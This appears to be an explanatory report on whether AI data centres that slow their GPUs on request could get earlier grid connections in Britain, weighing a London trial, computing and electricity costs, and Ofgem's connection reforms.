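The 40% fall in Texas emissions looks too large for an operator to count on. The model changed which power stations existed as well as when computers ran, and it put no limit on building new power stations. It also assumed perfect foresight, no cost for delaying work, and a single planner who controlled everything. The 40% is also measured against a case with equally large but inflexible data centres. Growth in data centres alone raised modelled Texas emissions by 58%, so a 40% fall from that level leaves emissions only about 5% below where they would have been without the growth.

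Data centres can produce savings with moderate flexibility. MIT CPC highlights a case in which they delivered substantial benefits when they could shift 12% of their load by up to 12 hours. The London trial's published ten-hour cut of 10% was similar in size and length. In general, costs depended more on how much work could be moved than on how long it could be delayed.

These results are also relevant to the London carbon test, in which the cluster followed the carbon intensity of Britain's supply. The data centres in the model moved their work to minimise cost, so the study does not show what would happen if they followed carbon instead. A carbon signal would steer them away from hours with a lot of coal power, even when those hours were cheap. But the signal reflects only the power stations running at that moment. If thousands of sites followed it for years, they would also influence which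 power stations owners built or closed, and a five-day test cannot measure that.

Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024, so flexible data centres there could not keep coal running as they did in the Mid-Atlantic model. They could still move work from one gas-fired hour to another and save little carbon. They would save the most carbon by using wind power that would otherwise go to waste. In Agora Energiewende's more ambitious European scenario, operators adjust the timing of about 20% of their annual load, which replaces 20 terawatt-hours of thermal generation with renewables and avoids 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035. That would require data centres to shift work routinely, not just in emergencies.

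## What cutting power costs a data centre, and what owners say they would accept

A data centre that slows its GPUs helps the power system but has less computing to sell. At current British prices, the computing the London cluster would lose in a deep cut is usually worth several times the electricity it would save. A developer might still agree to such cuts in exchange for an earlier grid connection, which could be worth far more than the lost computing.

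### The price of a two-hour cut

A 40% cut lowers the cluster's load by 52 kW, which saves 104 kWh over two hours. Morley's *National Grid*, an independent website with live data on the British grid, recorded an average wholesale price of £131 per megawatt-hour (MWh) for one week in late October 2026. Power costs much more on days when supply is tight. BriefTea's *Record grid balancing costs of £75 million threaten UK energy bills* gives £327 per MWh for 3 December, the highest price since the 2022 energy crisis.

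A site can also sell the cut as flexibility. National Grid's *Flexibility Market Insights Report* (2026) shows that the company's local networks paid £2.4 million for 6.5 GWh of flexibility in 2025/26, or £369 per MWh. National Grid Electricity Distribution counted more than 110,000 dispatch events that year, averaging less than 60 kWh each, so the London cut would have been larger than most.

NESO has paid more through its Demand Flexibility Service, which rewards homes and businesses for using less electricity at busy times. The highest bid NESO accepted in winter 2024/25 was £1,290 per MWh. The service began in 2022 as an emergency measure, and NESO paid far more then. NESO's *Demand Flexibility Service* (2026) puts the first-year cost at £11.1 million for 3.3 GWh.

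| Price | Per MWh | Value of 104 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale, one week in late October 2026 | £131 | £14 |
| Wholesale, 3 December 2026 | £327 | £34 |
| National Grid's local flexibility, 2025/26 | £369 | £38 |
| Highest NESO bid, winter 2024/25 | £1,290 | £134 |
| NESO average, first year of the service | £3,360 | £349 |

The cluster's 96 GPUs provide 192 GPU-hours in two hours. If cutting power reduces throughput by 20%, the cluster loses 38 GPU-hours. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* listed the B300, a GPU of the same generation as the London cluster's, at $9.50 an hour in November 2026. At an assumed $1.33 to the pound, the lost computing would rent for £274.

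The loss is 20 times the value of the electricity at the October price, and seven times the local flexibility payment. A site paid to cut its power would receive that payment and save the price of the electricity, a total of only £52. Of the prices in the table, only NESO's first-year average would have covered the loss.

Rental prices vary widely. In October 2026, Thunder Compute's *NVIDIA B300 pricing* found B300s for between $7.10 and $17.80 an hour. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* put the median for the newest generation of GPUs at $5.45 an hour in November, though that group includes some cheaper chips. Even at $5.45, the lost computing is worth £157, three times what the site would gain.

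Cutting power is profitable, however, for the cheapest computing. Nebius also rents B300s on "preemptible" terms, which allow it to take the machine back, from $0.99 an hour. At that price the lost work is worth only £29, so the cut makes a profit of £23. An operator would profit if it could slow only jobs priced below the break-even point of about $1.80 per GPU-hour.

But the 20% loss is optimistic. It matches the result for the job that power caps slowed least in Emerald AI's tests on H200s. The earlier estimate for London, which had the lower-priority jobs running at half speed, was 43%. With that loss, the cluster gives up 83 GPU-hours, worth £590 on demand and £61 at the lowest preemptible price, so the cut loses money even on the cheapest work.

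### When the work is only postponed

A cut costs much less if the cluster can catch up on the work later using idle GPUs, because the operator still earns the rent. Making up 38 GPU-hours uses about 40 kWh of GPU electricity, which costs £5 at the October price, so the site keeps £47 of its £52.

Idle GPUs were hard to find in 2026. In the spring, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster to trying to buy drugs. Prices have risen since. In May, Nebius charged $6.10 an hour for a B300 in its UK region, and its general list price is now more than 50% higher than that. For a cloud company whose GPUs are always busy, the £274 figure is therefore closer to the true cost than the £5 figure.

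### What an earlier connection is worth

Developers mostly discuss flexibility as a way to get power sooner. Latitude Media's *A reality check on flexible data centers* (2026) reports that large technology companies used to shift work for environmental reasons or to save money, but now talk almost exclusively about avoiding long waits for a connection. Norris, who led the Duke study, told E&E News (*How data centers can learn to turn off and help the grid*) that trading flexibility for speed was "the holy grail for hyperscalers", meaning the largest cloud companies.

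Cloud companies are in a hurry to get power because their business is growing quickly and they can serve customers only from data centres that have it. In the year to early 2026, Google's cloud revenue rose by 63% and Microsoft's Azure business grew by 40%, according to figures from the research group Halcyon reported by Construction Dive.

A rough calculation for a 100 MW site shows how much a year's head start might be worth. It uses these assumptions:

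- All 100 MW goes to computing equipment. At London's 1.35 kW per GPU, that is enough for about 74,000 GPUs.
- The building costs £9.5 million per MW, the average that Ofgem uses, according to techUK's *Ofgem details proposals to remove speculation from the demand connections queue* (2026). The total is £950 million, which probably excludes the GPUs.
- The building earns 10% of its cost each year after running expenses, or £95 million.
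- In return for connecting a year early, the site cuts its load by 40% for 60 hours a year, as in the imaginary substation.
- Lost computing is worth $9.50 per GPU-hour.

If the cuts reduce throughput by 20%, the data centre loses 886,000 GPU-hours a year, worth £6.3 million. The £95 million from opening a year early would cover these losses for 15 years. Selling the same 2,400 MWh of cuts to a local network would bring in only £0.9 million a year, and a customer with a non-firm connection typically gets no payment.

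The deal is much less attractive if the cuts are frequent or if they slow the jobs more. The table includes a case with 177 hours of cuts, the average in Duke's estimate for 98 GW of new load. This case overstates the cost somewhat, because most of the cuts in that study were shallower than 40%.

| Hours of cuts a year | Throughput lost | Cost per year | Years that £95 million would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
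| 60 | 20% | £6.3 million | 15 |
| 60 | 43% | £13.6 million | 7 |
| 177 | 20% | £18.7 million | 5 |
| 177 | 43% | £40.2 million | 2.4 |

The £95 million is the least reliable figure here. It is based on tenants filling the building on the first day, and a later opening would only delay some of this income, since a building that opens later may also close later. A company that can install its GPUs in another country also loses less by waiting. But the figure excludes the profits of the cloud company using the building. If that company rented out 74,000 GPUs for 70% of the year at Sarı's median price, it would take in about £1.9 billion, although much of that would pay for the chips.

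Waiting for a connection can also tie up money. Under a fee that Ofgem proposed in July 2026, a 100 MW project would have to put up £24 million to £71 million when it accepts a connection offer, and would get the money back once the site has power. techUK, which represents technology companies, supports a fee in principle but says one this high would drive investment away from the UK.

### Who pays for the slowdown

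In the 100 MW example, the building's owner gains from the early connection, while the owners of the computing jobs lose processing time. A contract has to share the gain between them.

Nebius, a cloud company, normally charges by the second while a customer's virtual machine is running, and stops charging for the GPUs when the machine stops. If Conductor capped the GPUs, the customer would pay full price for slower work, whereas stopping the machine would lose Nebius the income. The London partners did not have to choose between the two, because no paying customers were using the cluster.

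Refunding customers for the work they lose would be cheap. A job that runs at half speed for 100 hours a year loses 50 hours of work, or 0.6% of a year's work. Customers would presumably want a bigger discount, since a delay might come the night before a deadline.

Cloud companies already sell computing that they may interrupt, and the discount gives some idea of what customers want in return. In May, Nebius charged $3.40 an hour for a preemptible B300 in its UK region, 44% below the on-demand price. Verda, another cloud company, charges half price for similar "spot" computing on a B300 with extra security features. These customers accept the risk of interruption at any hour, so a contract that limited interruptions to 100 hours a year should need a much smaller discount. But it would have to compete with other offers, such as Verda's 25% discount for customers who commit to two years.

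These prices are better evidence than a statement of intent because companies have to find customers willing to pay them. They do not show how many customers buy on those terms, and a site's largest possible cut depends on that number. Under the earlier assumptions for London, the cluster could cut its load by 40% without affecting other jobs only if interruptible jobs used at least 65% of the GPU power.

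A company that trains its own models does not have to persuade customers to accept delays. It knows which training runs can wait, and its managers can decide whether an earlier grid connection is worth a slower project. Google is in this position when it slows its own machine-learning work. But if a delayed training run holds up a product, the company could lose far more than the rental price of the GPUs.

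### What developers told Ofgem

Ofgem's *Summary of Call for Input Responses* (2026) is the fullest account of what British developers say they would accept. Ofgem asked for views between 13 February and 13 March 2026 and received 120 responses, including 39 from companies developing large sites that use electricity and 18 from companies developing both generation and demand.

Respondents considered non-firm connections and two other arrangements that could get a site connected sooner. A demand-led flexibility agreement would commit the customer to adjusting its load. A phased agreement would raise the site's permitted load in steps over several years.

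| Arrangement | Support | Oppose | No view | Data-centre developers in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand-led flexibility | 61 | 5 | 54 | 19 |
| Non-firm | 43 | 11 | 66 | 17 |
| Phased | 59 | 3 | 58 | 24 |

Data-centre developers most favoured phased connections, which require the least of them. A new site often fills up gradually, so it may not need its full supply at first, and the operator doesn't have to slow any computing jobs. Non-firm connections had the fewest supporters and the most opponents. Only 15 of the 39 demand developers backed them, though many of the others gave no view.

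Ofgem noticed that respondents used "firm", "non-firm" and "flexibility" inconsistently, so those counted as supporting the same option may have wanted different things.

Most respondents who supported non-firm connections set conditions. They wanted the connections to remain voluntary, with limits on curtailment, a method for measuring it, notice periods and clarity about compensation. A few argued that the agreement should state how and when the connection would become firm. Some of this caution arose because local network companies had previously offered connections with very high levels of curtailment.

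A few respondents told Ofgem that open-ended curtailment would undermine decisions to invest, especially in large data centres. Lenders are a large part of the reason. Suppose a site earns £150 million a year in rent, and each year spends £55 million on running costs and owes its lenders £75 million. If rent falls in proportion to the hours without power, a contract that limits shutdowns to 200 hours a year puts £3.4 million of rent at risk, and the site can easily make its loan payments. Without a limit, a lender has to consider a year in which the site is without power 15% of the time. Rent would then fall by £22.5 million, leaving £72.5 million after running costs, which is less than the £75 million due. The lender may refuse the loan even if such a year is very unlikely.

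Data-centre operators and trade associations made a similar objection to compulsory curtailment, which Ofgem is considering as a last resort. Ofgem expects its analysis to give a range for how often such cuts might happen, and a lender would have to plan for the worse end of that range.

The industry was more encouraging about what the computers can do. It told Ofgem that most data centres could be designed to have some flexibility, though it expects more from AI training sites than from cloud sites. Respondents suggested using batteries and on-site generation as well as software. A few warned that payments alone might not cover the cost of redesigning a site and its processes.

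These claims come from companies with a stake in the outcome, and none of them had to demonstrate a cut. A developer waiting for a connection has equally good reason to sound flexible and to ask for terms that would rarely require it to cut power. Google's cuts in Nebraska and the market for preemptible computing are stronger evidence of willingness, because in both cases someone gave up computing.

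### What network companies and bill payers want

Network companies have been slow to offer tailored terms. They told Ofgem that they have too many enquiries to handle, and that a special deal for one customer might look like discrimination against the others. Ofgem says the rules already allow them, in principle, to adapt an offer to a customer's needs. Developers also complained that early discussions with network companies do not always happen, so some apply for the wrong kind of connection.

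Bill payers were much less well represented in the consultation. Ofgem counted three advocacy groups, one non-governmental organisation and three private individuals among the 120 respondents, and it does not report their views on the flexible options separately. Ofgem, which has to protect consumers, says it wants the cost of connecting large sites to be split fairly.

Balancing the grid cost a record £75 million on 26 November 2026, and Craig Dyke of NESO said such costs "ultimately contribute to consumer bills", BriefTea reported. Flexible data centres could help to keep bills down if cutting their demand on days like that cost less than other ways of balancing the grid.

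Consumers and developers may disagree about how long the flexibility should last. A data centre that stays flexible can permanently remove the need for a new transformer. If its connection becomes firm after five years, as some developers would like, the network company has to install the transformer anyway, and other customers may have to pay part of the cost.

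## What the trial means for grid connections in Britain

No British data centre appears to have received an earlier grid connection on the grounds that software could lower its load. Network companies can already offer non-firm connections, and National Grid wants software like Emerald Conductor to support new kinds of agreement. But the rules that might make such offers routine were still under discussion in early December 2026, while hundreds of data centres waited to connect.

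### How much is waiting

Between November 2024 and June 2025, the demand with a contract to connect in Great Britain tripled from 41 GW to 125 GW. Ofgem's total was made up of 97 GW on the transmission network and 28 GW on local networks. Data centres accounted for about 73 GW of the total, in some 315 projects, according to Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation on managing the queue.

Ofgem published a newer count on 7 December 2026, listing 75.8 GW of data centres in 373 projects, with 8.2 GW due to connect by 2030. The campaign group Foxglove publicised the figures the same day. Campbell (2026), in *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds*, compared the 75.8 GW with a UK winter peak of 51.5 GW. The total is 168% of the 45 GW peak that Ofgem uses for Great Britain.

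The 8.2 GW figure is more useful for judging what the grid must cope with soon. In April, NESO told the AI Energy Council, where ministers meet energy and technology companies, that 6 GW was manageable but going further would need more work, according to the *AI Energy Council minutes* (2026). Only about 2 GW of data centres had a connection in November, according to *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026). Projects are often delayed, though, and a new site can take years to reach its full load.

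The average project in Ofgem's new count would need about 200 MW, equal to the demand of 1,500 clusters like the one in the London trial. In the earlier count, 40 projects of 500 MW or more made up 43% of the data-centre queue. NGET told a forum held by the trade body REA (2026) that some requests for a single site now exceed 1 GW in areas where the network already has little spare capacity, such as south-west London. techUK's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* reports that some projects face a wait of up to eight years.

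### Projects that may never be built

Ofgem calls a project non-viable if it is unlikely ever to draw power, for example because it cannot get planning permission or finance. A project with no credible end user is speculative. The Stack's *300+ data centres jostle for new UK grid connections* quotes an industry source as saying of the queue that "nobody in this industry believes all of that is real".

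Developers have had good reason to apply anyway. A place in the queue was cheap to get and keep, and it would be valuable if the site attracted a tenant. Greenberg Traurig's *The New Race for Power* compares it to a free call option, the right to buy something later at a price fixed now. NESO identified about 140 data centres with a combined demand of 50 GW. Of these, 71, with a combined demand of 20 GW, had a financial commitment and a final decision to invest.

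Flexible software cannot free capacity reserved for speculative projects. In the earlier imaginary substation, the equipment could securely carry 100 MW and existing customers drew up to 82 MW, which left room for a 30 MW data centre if it could drop to 18 MW. Suppose a speculative developer already holds a firm contract for 18 MW there but does not intend to build. The planner still has to count that 18 MW, so the flexible site would have to shut down completely on the coldest evening. Even when existing customers drew only 70 MW, the site could draw no more than 12 MW.

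Removing the speculative project would free the 18 MW only at that substation. Electrical Review's *Ofgem targets speculative data centre projects holding grid capacity* points out that the next applicant may be somewhere else and still need new equipment, land or planning permission. So queue reform and flexibility solve different problems, and a site in a crowded area may need both.

### What the trial partners propose

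In the white paper, Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius propose three ways to connect flexible data centres sooner and reward them for cutting their load.

They first want more data centres to accept non-firm connections, which the operator may curtail at specific times. Existing agreements of this kind can allow the operator to cut off the whole supply, so the London results would fit a partly non-firm agreement much better. The data centre at the imaginary substation could have 18 MW of firm supply and 12 MW that the operator could withdraw, which is a 40% cut. Ofgem has mentioned partial non-firm agreements as a possible route for flexibility, but has not set out standard terms for them.

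The partners' proposed market for "compute-as-flexibility" would pay large customers higher prices for reducing or moving their load. The partners argue that this income would make computing cheaper for British companies. At the flexibility prices in the previous section, however, a busy data centre would usually lose more by slowing its GPUs than it would earn.

The third proposal is for dynamic transmission tariffs, which would charge large sites less for using the network when it has spare capacity. These tariffs could also influence data centres that already have a connection. Britain has spare wind power to use. The Royal Academy of Engineering told the AI Energy Council that British wind farms had to hold back 8.3 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of almost 1 GW.

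In the "Doldrums" test, the cluster only held a 10% cut for ten hours, but the white paper claims the test showed a data centre moving its work to follow the wind, and uses it to support the tariff proposal. The carbon test is better evidence because the load followed a signal every five minutes.

A tariff would also have to save a site a lot of money before its owner slowed any full-price work. On the previous section's assumptions, 100 hours of 40% cuts a year would cost a 100 MW site about £10.5 million in lost computing, even if throughput fell by only 20%. The owner would postpone work that can wait, or that it sells very cheaply, for a much smaller saving.

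### Curate: a fee for holding a place

Ofgem, the government and NESO have divided their reforms into three parts, called Curate, Plan and Connect. Curate is meant to remove projects that will not be built.

Its main proposal is a commitment fee for data centres above 40 MW. Ofgem would set the fee at between 2.5% and 7.5% of the average cost of building a data centre, or £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt. A 100 MW project would pay about £24 million to £71 million. A developer who withdrew before the site had power would lose the fee.

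The fee would make speculative applications riskier. A developer might have a 10% chance of finding a tenant for a 100 MW site and plan to withdraw otherwise. If holding a place in the queue costs nothing, any possible profit makes it worth applying. With a £71 million fee, the developer would need to expect a profit of about £640 million from success to balance the 90% chance of losing the fee. With the lowest fee in Ofgem's range, the required profit would be about £214 million.

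The fee depends on the capacity a project requests, and a developer who later reduced that capacity would also have to pay. This gives developers a reason to request only what they need. At the top rate, a developer who could manage with 60 MW instead of 100 MW would have to secure £28.5 million less.

Members of the REA forum worried that the fee would favour large, wealthy cloud companies over British developers, who often apply three to five years before a site opens and before they have a tenant. This is a serious difficulty because these developers look much like speculators from the outside.

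Ofgem's proposed milestones would help tell them apart. At set points, a developer would have to show that it had a credible customer, had ordered electrical equipment with long delivery times, and had the money and technical ability to finish. Developers who plan to lease or sell their sites would follow a separate path from those who will run the computers themselves. A project that missed a milestone could lose its place.

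Both measures would apply to projects already in the queue. If every data centre in the December count stayed, the fees would require developers to provide £18 billion to £54 billion in security, or slightly less excluding the smallest sites. Many developers would presumably leave the queue rather than provide it.

### Plan: priority for strategic projects

The government leads the Plan part. In March 2026 it published *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*, a consultation on using powers from the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 to give important projects priority. Data centres would compete for this priority with other customers, such as electric-vehicle charging hubs and factories switching from gas to electricity.

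The test here is strategic importance, so flexibility would help a data centre only if the government counted it towards that. National Grid hopes to influence the rules, and said in March that the partners would share the trial's data with regulators and policymakers, partly to help them decide how flexible sites could qualify for faster and larger connections.

The government is also steering developers towards places with spare capacity. NGET is helping to find this capacity in AI Growth Zones, for example at former coal power stations. A data centre there might connect quickly without offering any flexibility.

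### Connect: the measures that concern flexibility

The Connect part covers new ways of connecting customers. Some of it would let developers build their own high-voltage equipment. Ofgem cites projects in Ireland, where most customers already do this, that finished 11 months sooner and cost about 20% less. The rest covers how large sites behave once they are running, and includes three kinds of flexibility measure.

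Alternative connection agreements include phased, non-firm and "N-1" connections. In a phased agreement, a site might start with 20 MW and rise to 100 MW as the network company finishes its upgrades. Ofgem is considering making data centres disclose how quickly they expect to grow and how much of their capacity they will use, which would help planners avoid allowing for demand that never arrives. An N-1 connection would presumably supply the site in full only while all the nearby equipment was working. Of these agreements, a 40-second response matters most for an N-1 connection, because the site would have to cut its load after a fault before the remaining equipment overheated.

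**Voluntary flexibility services** would reward data centres for helping the grid. Ofgem planned a Flex Technical Taskforce to work out how much flexibility each part of the grid needs and how much different kinds of data centre can offer. The taskforce could learn from the London results, but most British sites do not run fine-tuning jobs like those that made up much of the trial.

**Operational control measures** would let NESO order cuts in demand when the system was under severe stress. Ofgem describes this as a possible backstop and has not decided whether it is necessary. The reasoning is that planners can accept more data centres if they know NESO can curtail them in an emergency. For example, NESO could let another 2 GW of data centres connect even if there might not be enough generation to run them all on the worst evening of the year, because it could curtail them that evening.

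Members of the AI Energy Council preferred voluntary measures. Cloud companies said they often cannot tell which of their customers' jobs support critical national infrastructure, so a compulsory cut might affect a hospital or a bank. Some members distinguished between switching a site off and gradually lowering its load, which they suggested doing by controlling the chips. In the London trial, Conductor gradually lowered the cluster's load while the most important jobs kept running. This ability would be of little use if the rules allowed NESO only to disconnect a site.

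### What had been decided by December 2026

Ofgem promised several documents for autumn 2026. The table shows where each measure appeared to stand in early December.

| Measure | Next step promised | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Developers building high-voltage equipment and handing it over | Consultation in autumn | Ofgem has decided to use new legal powers, but the detailed rules are not settled |
| Commitment fee and milestones | Decision later in 2026 | Proposed; consultation closed on 16 September |
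| Priority for strategic projects | Government decision | Proposed; consultation has closed |
| Explanation of the available connection agreements | Update in autumn | No published update apparent |
| Voluntary flexibility | Taskforce report to the AI Energy Council in autumn | No published report apparent |
| Mandatory curtailment | Consultation in autumn, if needed | Under study; no consultation apparent |

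These may not all be overdue. The taskforce may have reported to the AI Energy Council in private, since the published minutes of the council's April meeting are dated June. Ofgem may also have decided it did not need to consult on mandatory curtailment. But on 20 November, Anthony at GridteamAI still described the commitment fee as a proposal.

Ofgem expected the next window for connection applications to open in the last quarter of 2026. It wanted developers to know by then how the rules were likely to change, even if the changes took longer. Without that information, a developer would have to guess how often a non-firm site might lose power and whether NESO might later gain the authority to curtail firm sites too.

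Wider reforms to the connections process have already brought some connection dates forward without flexible computing. Ofgem reports that these reforms have moved about 7.8 GW of projects forward by an average of six years.

### How a flexible site could connect sooner

Conductor could get a data centre connected earlier only if several organisations relied on it in a contract. The London trial provides evidence for some of the steps towards this.

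| Step | Who would act | What London contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a flexible agreement | NESO and the network company | No direct evidence, since the trial was not part of a connection application |
| Decide how much load to plan for | Network planners | The depth and speed of cuts on a small cluster |
| Tell the site to cut | A control room | Remote instructions, some without notice |
| Check the cut | The network company or NESO | Power readings for racks, not a whole site |
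| Respond to a failure | Whoever the agreement names | No evidence, since the partners reported no failures |

Ofgem thinks the rules already allow tailored connection offers, but NGET seems less sure. At the REA forum in August, NGET listed non-firm, phased and "flexibility-backed" connections among the products it was deploying, and named Emerald AI as an example of the platforms it was trialling. But it also asked regulators to accept the risks of non-firm and phased connections, and a network engineer might reasonably want that acceptance in writing before leaving a transformer out of a design.

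Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius write that planners need flexible load to be as dependable as infrastructure, by which they mean "repeatable, enforceable, and verifiable". At the imaginary substation, a planner would have to count the 30 MW data centre as 18 MW on the coldest evening.

One way to justify this is to trust the software, but the London trial had too few events to show that it is reliable enough. As calculated earlier, even a perfect record over the trial's 22 events is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 13%. Suppose a transformer fails and the site has to cut its load on 20 evenings before engineers can replace it. At a 13% failure rate, the site would miss two or three of those evenings and overload the remaining transformer each time. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate was below 1%, the partners would need about 300 independent events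 in a row without a failure.

The other way is to install a circuit breaker that disconnects the site if it stays above 18 MW after an instruction. The planner could then rely on the breaker, which is familiar equipment, and the data centre would be responsible for the software. Conductor would still be valuable because it would spare the owner a sudden shutdown. This arrangement needs much less proof from the trial, but it may need a change to the rules, because NESO's planning standard mostly does not count automatic disconnection after a fault as transmission capacity.

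The trial is most useful for showing that a data centre can act on instructions from outside. NGET sent the requests, chose their timing and received a response within about a minute. A commercial site would also need a secure link to the control room and a safe response if that link failed, such as dropping automatically to its firm limit.

A connection agreement could set a limit of 18 MW at the meter where the site joins the network. Checking that limit would not require an estimate of how much the site would have drawn without the instruction. The London percentages are hard to verify because they depend on such a baseline, which is open to argument. The meter would also count the power used for cooling, which the trial did not measure. In London, NGET and EPRI requested percentage cuts, although the white paper notes that a grid signal can instead set a target in kilowatts.

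The white paper does not propose a penalty for a site that fails to reduce its power use when instructed. A financial penalty would be effective only if it cost the site more than obeying the instruction. On the earlier assumptions, a 40% cut costs a 100 MW site roughly £105,000 an hour in lost computing if throughput falls by 20%, and more than twice that if it falls by 43%. If the penalty were £50,000 an hour, ignoring the instruction would be cheaper. The agreement could instead reduce the site's permitted load after repeated failures, which would threaten the early connection that made the deal worthwhile.

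Other companies are offering different ways to connect data centres sooner. Axle Energy told the REA forum that Britain's networks use only 30–50% of their capacity. It wants data centres to pay for flexibility in nearby electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, so that the network has room for the data centres to run without interruption. Axle says this could bring a connection forward by at least four years in some places, but it was still developing the service in August.

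### National Grid's case

Steve Smith of National Grid argues that data centres could lower other customers' bills. He said in Cleaning Up's *Can We Stop Data Centres Breaking The Grid?* (2026), a podcast that National Grid helps to fund, that most of a network's costs are fixed, so the cost per unit of electricity falls as the network carries more.

If a hypothetical network costs £100 million a year and delivers 20 terawatt-hours, customers pay £5 for each megawatt-hour. A new 100 MW data centre running at 80% capacity would use another 0.7 terawatt-hours. If it needed no new equipment, the charge would fall to £4.83. If connecting it added £5 million a year in costs, the charge would rise to £5.07. Customers gain only if the extra cost stays below £3.5 million a year, which is why Smith wants data centres that can fit into the existing network.

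Smith also says that companies choosing where to build care most about "speed to power", and that they want to come to Britain even though its electricity is expensive by international standards. NGET told the REA forum that developers want certainty about power before they invest, while network companies want committed customers before they build. A non-firm connection could help both, because the site could open and start paying while the network company finished the upgrades.

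Flexible demand can reduce the need to reinforce the wider network, but a large site still needs a transformer and cables to connect to it. Smith acknowledges that a site of several hundred megawatts needs its own connection point at a substation, and sometimes a new substation. His statement in the white paper that data centres can connect "without major new network capacity" is therefore too broad for the largest projects.

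Smith runs the investment arm that holds National Grid's stake in Emerald AI. He told the podcast that National Grid gives start-ups a chance to prove their products on its networks and then shares in their success as an investor.

### The critics

Foxglove objects to the growth of data centres itself. Campbell, its advocacy director, describes a "gold-rush" that is "increasingly out of control" and argues that building even a fraction of the data centres in the queue would greatly increase climate pollution and the burden on energy supplies. He accuses the government of letting the industry expand with little thought for the public or the environment.

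Campbell's 150% figure includes many projects that will never be built, but flexible software does not resolve his main objection. Cutting a site's load by 40% for 60 hours a year would relieve the network at its busiest moments, but it would reduce the site's annual electricity use by only 0.3%, assuming the site does not make up the delayed work later. If flexibility also let the site open three years earlier, the site would use three more years of electricity.

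Several members of the AI Energy Council warned that non-firm connections could discourage investment or send it abroad, and said that flexibility should not become an excuse for building too few power stations. They also feared that sites with non-firm connections would run diesel generators whenever the grid cut them off.

Some developers are already looking for other sources of power. In June, Ofgem counted about 117 active enquiries and applications for gas connections. It understood that most came from data centres hoping to open before they had a full electricity supply. An earlier non-firm connection might let some of them avoid building gas plants. They might still need diesel for any part of a cut in grid demand that they could not make by slowing their computers.
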